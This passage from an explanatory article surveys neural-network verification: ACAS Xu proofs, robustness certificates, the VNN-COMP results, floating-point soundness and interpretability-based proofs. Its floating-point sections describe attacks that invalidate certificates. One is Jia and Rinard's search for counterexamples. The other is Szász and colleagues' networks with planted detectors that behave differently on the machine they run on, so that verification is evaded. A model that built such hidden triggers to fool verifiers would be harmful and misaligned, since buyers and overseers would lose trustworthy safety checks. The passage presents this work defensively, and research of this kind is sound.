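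If the question had been whether y can reach 0.5, the first two steps would have found x = 0.5 without any split. Reluplex also tightens the bounds as it runs. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others.

### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying this kind of property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Searching for a violation is in NP because running the network once is enough to check a proposed violation. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

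The proof of this second part turns logical formulas into networks. The clause "A or B or not C", for example, becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C))).

With 1 for true and 0 for false, this is 0 when A and B are false and C is true, and 1 in every other case. A network that adds up many such clauses can reach the highest possible total only if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

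The result concerns the hardest possible networks, and a network trained on flight data need not be one of them. For the property about an approaching intruder, Reluplex needed only about 1,240 splits per network. But such a low number isn't guaranteed. On another property, Reluplex took less than three hours per network on average for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four, though all 45 had the same architecture.

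Proofs are also harder to check than violations, which anyone can confirm by running the network. To accept a proof, a reader has to trust the verifier or repeat its work. Katz and colleagues proved that their algorithm is sound and complete, but their program used rounded numbers for speed, which they acknowledge does not guarantee soundness. As a safeguard, the program measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth.

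### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
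| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
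| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

On eight simpler questions with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

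The properties were refuted for different reasons, and in one case the property itself was mistaken. Katz and colleagues had expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst advisory for a distant, slow intruder. After finding violations in 35 networks, they decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The violation after "weak left" occurred on an input where the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

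Verifiers have since become far faster, and their developers now compare them in an international competition. By 2019 a tool called ReluVal could answer 52.5 million questions about a similar system in 5.54 processor-hours, or under half a millisecond each. These questions were easier because they involved tiny ranges of inputs and networks with 125 neurons.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

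All ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single run of one network. Avoiding a collision is a closed-loop property, because each advisory changes the drone's path, which changes the next second's inputs, and also determines which network runs next. A closed-loop proof therefore has to combine the networks with a model of how aircraft move.

The property about an approaching intruder shows that an open-loop proof may establish little about collisions. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the required advisory comes too late to prevent one. Julian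 and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the properties that Katz and colleagues tested "only sanity checks".

Open-loop results can still serve as parts of a larger proof. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes how researchers grouped 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs with known correct advisories into clusters and used Reluplex to check whether the network behaves consistently throughout each cluster. They proved that the network always gives the correct advisory in 125 regions, and that it never gives a particular wrong one in another 52. A system-level proof could use each result as a contract, meaning a guarantee about the network's output for any input in a given region. The system would also need a monitor to detect inputs outside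 these regions and switch to a safe fallback.

### The encounters that ended in near collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove closed-loop safety across the whole range of speeds and angles for which the networks were trained. They avoided reasoning about individual neurons by rounding the state of the aircraft before it reaches the network. There are then finitely many possible inputs, and the verifier can simply run the network on the ones it needs. Their method works backwards from collisions:

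1. Divide all the near-collision states into small groups. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states, and discard any state in which the advisory would have led somewhere else.
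4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves that the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the system's range, so the method has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision.

Rounding could have caused the near collision, so Bak and Tran then replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft stay apart in the replay, the researchers round more finely and search again.

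The model makes the system's task easy by assuming that its sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A safety proof under these assumptions would be little evidence of safety in real flights, where pilots delay and intruders turn. But if a system fails even under these conditions, noise and delay can't be the cause.

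The search usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters. In one, a slow drone starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but can't get out of the way in time. Arguably no controller would have done better with that range, and Bak and Tran suggest extending it. The range is a weaker excuse in another encounter, where the intruder approaches from behind and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. At that point the angle for the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π, so the network receives very different inputs for almost the same situation.

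Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same ideal assumptions. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, batches averaged 17 near collisions. When their vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. A tester who saw no near collisions in a batch could have used the 3/N rule to conclude, correctly, that the failure rate was at most two in a million, but would not have learned that dangerous encounters existed.

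None of this contradicts the properties that Katz and colleagues proved, because a network can satisfy all of them and still steer a drone into another aircraft. Bak and Tran's findings apply only to networks trained on an early prototype, and they don't establish whether the lookup table would have handled the same encounters better. Since the table and the networks had almost the same near-collision rate in simulation, some of the faults may come from the table.

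### Systems with closed-loop proofs

Bak and Tran did prove safety under narrower conditions. If the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounding has no near collisions, and the proof took about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found an encounter in which the original networks fail. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, but a designer could build the rounding into the drone so that the system in use matches the one in the proof. Bak and Tran point out that the controller would then behave like a large lookup table.

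Julian and Kochenderfer designed two simpler systems inspired by the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xu, and worked forwards from the start of an encounter. They divided the possible states into small cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later, assuming that any of those advisories might apply anywhere in the cell. This method overestimates which states are reachable, so if it finds no near collision, the system is safe within the assumed limits on how the aircraft move. If it does find one, the overestimate may be the reason.

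Their first system, VerticalCAS, advises a pilot to climb or descend. They proved it safe against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration differs from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed with a three-second delay in the pilot's response, because the network could reverse an advisory while the pilot was still following it, then reverse it again before the pilot responded. A rule against repeated reversals made the system provably safe.

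The second, HorizontalCAS, gives turning advisories like those of ACAS Xu. With speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second and exact turn rates, the proof guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then recalculated the table with a lower penalty for issuing alerts and trained new networks on it. These networks turn the drone earlier and more often, and the new proof allows the turn rates to vary by 0.2 degrees per second. They couldn't prove safety with position errors of 5%, or when both aircraft fly at the same speed. An intruder at least as fast and agile as the drone could chase it, so no such guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the intruder behaves.

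Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that Julian and Kochenderfer check for collisions only at separate instants. For HorizontalCAS with exact turn rates, the margin is large enough to rule out a collision between checks. The aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so if they are at least 1,046 feet apart at each check, they can't come within 850 feet in between. The objection matters more for the proof by Bak and Tran, who also check once a second, because two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,000 feet per second each could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks.

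Clavière and colleagues covered every instant of an encounter in their analysis of the ACAS Xu networks. They assumed that both aircraft are at the same altitude, with speeds of 700 and 600 feet per second, and that the drone first detects the intruder at 8,000 feet. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The remaining 9.7% are unproved but don't necessarily lead to collisions. Most of the difficult cases involve intruders approaching from the left or right. The team suggests switching to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in an unproved state.

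### What made this case favourable

These proofs depended on features that few other networks share. Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so Bak and Tran could cover the possible encounters with a few million rounded cases. The motion of the aircraft follows known equations, at least when they hold constant speeds and turn rates. The event to avoid also has an exact definition, in feet.

The lookup table also helped engineers check the network. Clavière and colleagues note that a network's expected behaviour is usually available only as a set of examples, which don't define what it should do on other inputs. Here the designers had calculated the preferred advisory for 120 million states before anyone trained a network, so when Reluplex found an odd advisory, engineers could look up what it should have been.

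## Image classifiers: robustness certificates and the hardware they run on

An image classifier turns the pixel values of a picture into a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Engineers checking one have no equivalent of the ACAS Xu lookup table and no definition of "cat" in terms of pixels. Researchers therefore usually prove that small changes to a particular picture don't change its label, which requires no such definition.

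### Local robustness

A classifier is locally robust at an image x, within a distance ε, if it gives the same label to every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The distance is usually the largest change to any one colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each rise or fall by up to two levels.

This became the standard property after *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label. Two pictures that people can't tell apart should get the same label, however "cat" is defined.

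Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct. A classifier that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust, and so is one that mistakes a particular dog for a cat and keeps that label under small changes to the image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Certified accuracy doesn't guarantee anything about a new photograph, which needs its own proof. Local robustness also doesn't cover fog, or a small rotation that changes many pixels by a large amount.

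Some researchers verify classifiers against more natural changes. In MetaRoom, a set of test problems, a camera moves or turns slightly in a room, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Image classifiers also have far more inputs than ACAS Xu. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can take five values, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures to check, so Bak and Tran's method of running the network on every relevant rounded input is infeasible.

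### Linear bounds

Most leading verifiers first look for a lower bound on the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If the margin stays above zero for every allowed image and every rival, the classifier is robust.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which can each vary between −1 and 1, and the margin is

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Interval arithmetic finds that each ReLU outputs at most 2, so m is at least −1.5, which proves nothing. As in the |x| example, a verifier can do better by replacing each ReLU with a straight line. If a neuron's incoming sum z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 2)/2. Adding this bound for the two neurons gives

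(x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the sum is at most 3 and m is at least −0.5.

In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the margin, replacing the ReLUs layer by layer with linear bounds, until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. The lowest value of that function is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the pixels.

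The true minimum of m is 0.5, so the classifier in the example is robust even though the linear bounds fail to prove it. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the second neuron outputs 0, but its line allows an output of 1. No tighter straight line works for that neuron over its whole range. The bounds are loose because they treat each neuron separately, ignoring that the two neurons can't both output 2. The problem gets worse in deeper networks, because loose bounds on one layer widen the ranges of the next, and wider ranges require looser lines.

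### Branch and bound

A verifier can recover the lost precision by splitting on whether neurons are on or off, as Reluplex does. In the example, splitting on both neurons gives four cases, in which the ReLUs add up to 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. None of these exceeds 2, so m is at least 0.5 and the property holds. In a larger network, the verifier calculates linear bounds for each case, discards the cases where the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. This procedure is called branch and bound.

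The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, named after two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds. For an uncertain neuron, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z), and the tool searches for the values of α that give the best final bound. The β values make use of the splits. To find an upper bound on a quantity in the case where z ≥ 0, the tool can add βz to it, with β ≥ 0. This never lowers the quantity within that case, so any upper bound on the sum is also an upper bound on the original quantity. A good choice of β lowers the sum at points where z < 0, which would otherwise loosen the bound.

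The tool also adds constraints that each involve several neurons. In the example, one such constraint could be that the two outputs add up to at most 2, which would prove the property without any splits. Graphics processors suit all of these calculations because they can work on many cases in parallel.

A comparison in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, indicates how much branch and bound adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds with adjustable α, but never splits. On 200 robustness problems for CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 categories, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of branch and bound, because the designers had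 removed the problems that the simplest linear bounds could prove.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Verification is much easier if the network was trained with it in mind. Certified training adds to the ordinary loss on the images an upper bound on the error over all allowed changes to each image. Gradient descent then moves the weights towards values for which the bounds are tight, typically by leaving fewer neurons uncertain. The bounds used in training are often simple intervals, because training recalculates them at every step.

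Training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy. A newer method, MTL-IBP, trains on a weighted average of two losses, one from the interval bounds and one from the worst altered images that a quick search can find. The weight controls how much accuracy the designer gives up to make robustness easier to prove.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used MTL-IBP to train six classifiers that he describes as state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a harder image collection with 200 categories.

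| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

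Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get more than 95% of images right. A designer who wants proofs for changes of eight levels has to accept a classifier that gets less than 60% right, with proofs for only about a third of all images.

The timeouts make some comparisons uncertain. For changes of two levels, the standard network appears more robust than the wide one, but the order would reverse if every timed-out image were robust, with the wide network at 74.6% and the standard one at 72.6%. The wide network may simply be harder to verify. Its timeouts alone took about 400 hours of computing, and Kaulen warns that better training is of limited use if establishing the resulting guarantees takes too much computation.

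### Randomised smoothing

Another approach does not require examining the network's internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, runs f on each noisy copy and outputs the most common label. The noise in each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

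Suppose f outputs label A with probability p_A on the noisy copies, and no other label has a probability above p_B. Then g gives label A to every image within a distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

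The formula comes from the worst case for f. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The probability of A falls fastest if a flat boundary separates the copies labelled A from the rest and the cloud moves straight towards it. In that case, the probability of A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same reasoning, the probability of the strongest rival rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two values are equal when r = R, and in the example both are then 0.5.

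Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to an image's colour values, which are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.16 is enough to change one value from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value shifts by about 5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If it is spread over the roughly 150,000 values in a typical input from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each shifts by less than 1.

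The guarantee applies only to g, so an engineer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network f to save time has no guarantee. The guarantee is also statistical, because the engineer has to estimate p_A by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get label A, we can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Ten times as many samples would raise the radius only to about 2.2. At 99.9% confidence per certificate, a thousand certificates might include a false one.

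But smoothing works on networks far too large for branch and bound. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes of up to 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a separately trained network to remove the noise before classifying. These figures aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10 above, because the images, the distance and the kind of guarantee all differ.

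### The verification competition

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The regular track contains the sets of instances that at least half of the participants voted for. The table combines its 2026 results with those in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024).

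| Regular track | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of instances | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Ranked tools | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Instances solved by α,β-CROWN, the winner | 2,285 | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Incorrect results, all tools together | 787 | 62 | 1,135 |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 93.8% of the 3,373 regular instances. Vibecheck came second with 92.1%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT came third with 79.4%, and the basic SuperSimple solved 46%.

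The winner's share makes verification look easier than it is, because almost a third of the instances involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems, up from 64.5% in 2025, and 63% of the hard problems that Kaulen selected from his six networks. By contrast, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a time limit of under two minutes each, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time.

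The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but their size doesn't reliably predict how hard they are to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest, an ImageNet classifier called VGGNet-16, though some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties, for pixel changes of one level. Transformers multiply activations together, and this multiplication is harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The designers had also removed the transformer problems that linear bounds could easily solve.

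A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. The competition's organisers can't easily tell whether this is a breakthrough or a bug. They check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they count a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers had already removed any transformer problem for which a standard search could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

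Counts of incorrect results therefore need careful interpretation. Of the 1,135 in 2026, 955 came from Agate, an early prototype in which a late bug spoiled the counterexamples. In 2024, the scoring penalised two tools for correct answers in the wrong format. But some errors were real failures of soundness. The α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou, a tool from some of the Reluplex researchers, could wrongly report proofs for vision transformers. This happened because the optimisation software Marabou relied on found no solution where counterexamples should have existed.

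To catch such errors, the α,β-CROWN team designed 60 problems with counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. In 2026, their own tool gave one incorrect result on these problems and NeuralSAT gave eight. Ladner and colleagues want more rigorous soundness tests and less tuning of tools to particular problems. In the longer term, they would like each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

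### Proofs about real numbers, chips that round

Even a flawless verifier may prove a property of the wrong object, because it usually treats the network's numbers as exact and the chip rounds them. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. The order of operations can therefore change a result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Chips and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in whatever order is fastest for them, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

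Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a certificate. They used a complete verifier and image classifiers that other researchers had trained, and searched roughly as follows.

1. Adjust the brightness of an image until the verifier only just certifies it as robust.
2. Make the image very slightly different, so that the verifier finds a counterexample instead.
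3. Use that counterexample as a starting point to search near the certified image.

The search produced images within the certified distance that the real network labelled differently. Jia and Rinard also chose weights for a network specifically to mislead an incomplete verifier, and it did. The attack on the trained classifiers works only when the margin is almost zero, so it first adjusts the brightness. Rounding errors of this size would not invalidate a certificate with a comfortable margin.

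Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier is not safe merely because it tracks its own rounding and always rounds its bounds outwards. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the bounds contain the exact real-number output, from practical soundness, where they contain the deployed network's actual output. In the sums above, for example, a careful verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1, the true answer, while a chip that adds first outputs 0.

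Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this. Part of each network detects a feature of the machine it runs on, such as the precision of its numbers or the order of its additions, and changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The attack requires someone to plant the detector, so it matters most to buyers who rely on certificates for networks from untrusted suppliers. The result is weaker evidence about ordinarily trained networks, where there is no reason to expect a detector.

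Milder versions of the problem have appeared in the competition without any attacker. In 2025, the organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, which bases its "proofs" on samples and is not sound anyway. For the other tools, the number rose from 7 to 58. However, Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance also changes the property being checked, because a property that is true as written can become false when its limits are relaxed.

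### Repairs and their cost

The most direct fix is to prove that the margin is larger than any rounding error the chip could make. When a chip adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever order it adds them in. For 3,072 numbers, this is about 0.02% of that sum. But the verifier has to carry the error through every later layer, and the worst-case bounds grow along the way, so some robust images will lose their certificates. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness. Some existing tools handle part of the problem. PyRAT's developers claim that it is floating-point sound when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they use graphics processors for large networks.

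Engineers can also fix the deployment environment, so that the network always runs on the same chip with the same software and order of operations. They lose some speed and must check the network again after every upgrade. In 2026, the competition's organisers fixed the software versions they used to replay counterexamples. They acknowledge that this makes their verdicts reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for other machines.

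A more radical option is to use networks that calculate with whole numbers, because adding whole numbers is exact in any order unless they overflow. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), Jia and Rinard trained networks whose weights and activations take only two values. They verified these hundreds to thousands of times faster than real-valued networks of the same design, usually with comparable certified accuracy, though they had trained the networks to suit their verifier. In the 2026 competition, the tools found counterexamples to many of the 45 properties of binarised traffic-sign networks but proved none of the properties.

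The repair for randomised smoothing adds less computation. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) gives an example in which the standard method certifies a radius of 1.26 although an image only 0.8 away gets a different label. The paper's corrected method relies on the fact that digital images have a limited set of colour values. It runs at essentially the same speed as the standard one, and its certificates were very similar to the unsound ones on the classifiers tested.

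## A transformer that finds the largest number: turning explanations into proofs

A robustness certificate covers only pictures close to a given one, and the verifier doesn't need to know how the classifier works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all its possible inputs. Running the network on every input would settle this, but most networks have far too many inputs. The team therefore used an explanation of how the network works, like those researchers had found for modular addition, to write a shorter proof.

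Their networks take a list of K whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The team trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each on fewer than 2.5% of the lists. On average, the trained networks were right on 99.92% of all lists.

### How the network finds the maximum

Each network has a single attention layer and no layers of ReLU neurons. The attention layer gives every number in the list a score s and a weight proportional to eˢ, with the weights adding up to 1. It takes the weighted average of the vectors representing the numbers and turns the result into 64 output scores, one for each possible answer. The last number in the list also affects the output scores through a direct path that bypasses attention.

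Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend mostly to large numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.236, so each number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number just below it. In the list 50, 12, 30, 7, almost all the weight falls on 50. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, only about 53% of the weight does.

The order of the list and the direct path hardly matter. When the team removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but the maximum is that small in only about 0.01% of lists.

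### What counts as a good proof

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. People write the argument, which shows that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network with this architecture. The calculation is a record of running that program on one network's weights, and the program's output is the proved lower bound on that network's accuracy. A mistaken explanation can therefore lower the bound but can't make it false.

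Gross and colleagues judge a proof by the number of arithmetic operations its program needs and by its tightness, which is the proved accuracy divided by the true accuracy. A program that always outputs 0% gives a correct lower bound with no arithmetic, while checking every list gives a perfectly tight bound but needs the most operations. The team wrote 102 proof strategies between these extremes and ran them on all 151 networks. All the proofs treat the networks' numbers as exact, and the team left the rounding errors of real chips to later work.

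### From brute force to cheaper proofs

The brute-force proof uses no understanding of the network. It runs the network on all 16.8 million lists, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The next proof, called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, uses the fact that attention takes weighted averages. Consider the list 50, 12, 30, 7. Apart from the direct path, the right answer's lead over any wrong one is a fraction whose numerator is the sum of the four numbers' weighted contributions and whose denominator is their total weight. If we ignore position, adding the numerators and denominators for 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7 gives exactly twice the numerator and denominator for 50, 12, 30, 7. The lead for the mixed list therefore lies between the other two leads. The direct path doesn't change this, because all three lists end in 7. If the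 network is right on the two simpler lists, it is also right on the mixed one.

The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. Because position has little effect, it can also assume the worst order for each list without weakening the guarantee much. It calculates the network's internal tables once, then looks values up in them. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

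The cubic proof still checks every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs avoid this by using the finding that attention rises with the size of a number and hardly depends on the last number in the list. They put all numbers at least g below the maximum into one group and assume the worst case for that group. Lists with another number less than g below the maximum count as failures, which can noticeably lower the accuracy the proofs guarantee. With g = 2, every list that contains a number exactly one below the maximum counts as a failure, which is 6.1% of all lists.

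Bounding parts of a calculation separately also loosens the overall bound, as when interval arithmetic bounds each neuron on its own. Gross and colleagues reduced this loosening by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimum. The basic sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% with this step, compared with 34.9% without it.

Some of the sub-cubic strategies also simplify the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it could attend to. All the rows are nearly the same, so the table is close to rank one, meaning that a single pattern, multiplied by a constant for each row, nearly reproduces it. The table's strongest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. These proofs calculate with the strongest pattern and put a limit on the resulting error.

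| Proof | Understanding it uses | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | attention averages, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | attention rises with the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | the attention table is nearly rank one | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention and direct path | the direct path also has a simple pattern | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
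| Attention errors bounded without multiplying out the matrices | the attention table is nearly rank one | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last three strategies require no less computation than the basic sub-cubic proof. They reduce the computation needed for the attention part, but the team found no efficient way to check the copying part, which still requires a full matrix multiplication.

The proofs save much more computation on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%. Gross and colleagues tested their strategies on another 604 networks, with lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers.

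### Errors without a pattern

The bounds get worse because an explanation never matches the weights exactly, and a proof has to allow for the difference. Suppose the difference consists of 10,000 small terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01 with random sign. The size of their sum is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, but in the worst case it is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. If the right answer leads by 10, the network is almost certainly right, but a proof that uses only the size of each term can't rule out that they all have the same sign. With n terms, the typical total grows like √n and the worst case like n. A program could add up the actual terms for each input, but that would mean checking every input again.

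Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. It gets worse when errors pass through several matrices, and the attention table is the product of four. In the network they studied most closely, they removed the main patterns from each matrix and multiplied the remainders together. The entries in any row of the result differed by less than 1.85. But this multiplication takes a lot of computation, which the proof is supposed to avoid.

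When the team bounded each matrix by the most it can stretch any vector, and multiplied the four bounds, the limit on the difference rose to about 43. A measure that takes less computation, based on the squares of the entries, gave 2,732. The best method that takes a similar amount of computation to that measure gave 97. In the same units, the attention score rises by about 7 when a number increases by 1. A limit of 97 is therefore too loose to show that the network correctly ranks two numbers fewer than 14 apart, although the real error is too small to reverse the ranking of even neighbouring numbers.

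Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour. ARC, a funder of the project, has since tried this on the same transformer.

### A dispute about permutations

Proofs of this kind can also help to compare rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied them to networks that combine permutations, which are rearrangements of a set of objects. Given permutations x and y, the network must output the single permutation z that has the same effect as doing both. Two earlier teams had studied the same kind of network and reached different conclusions.

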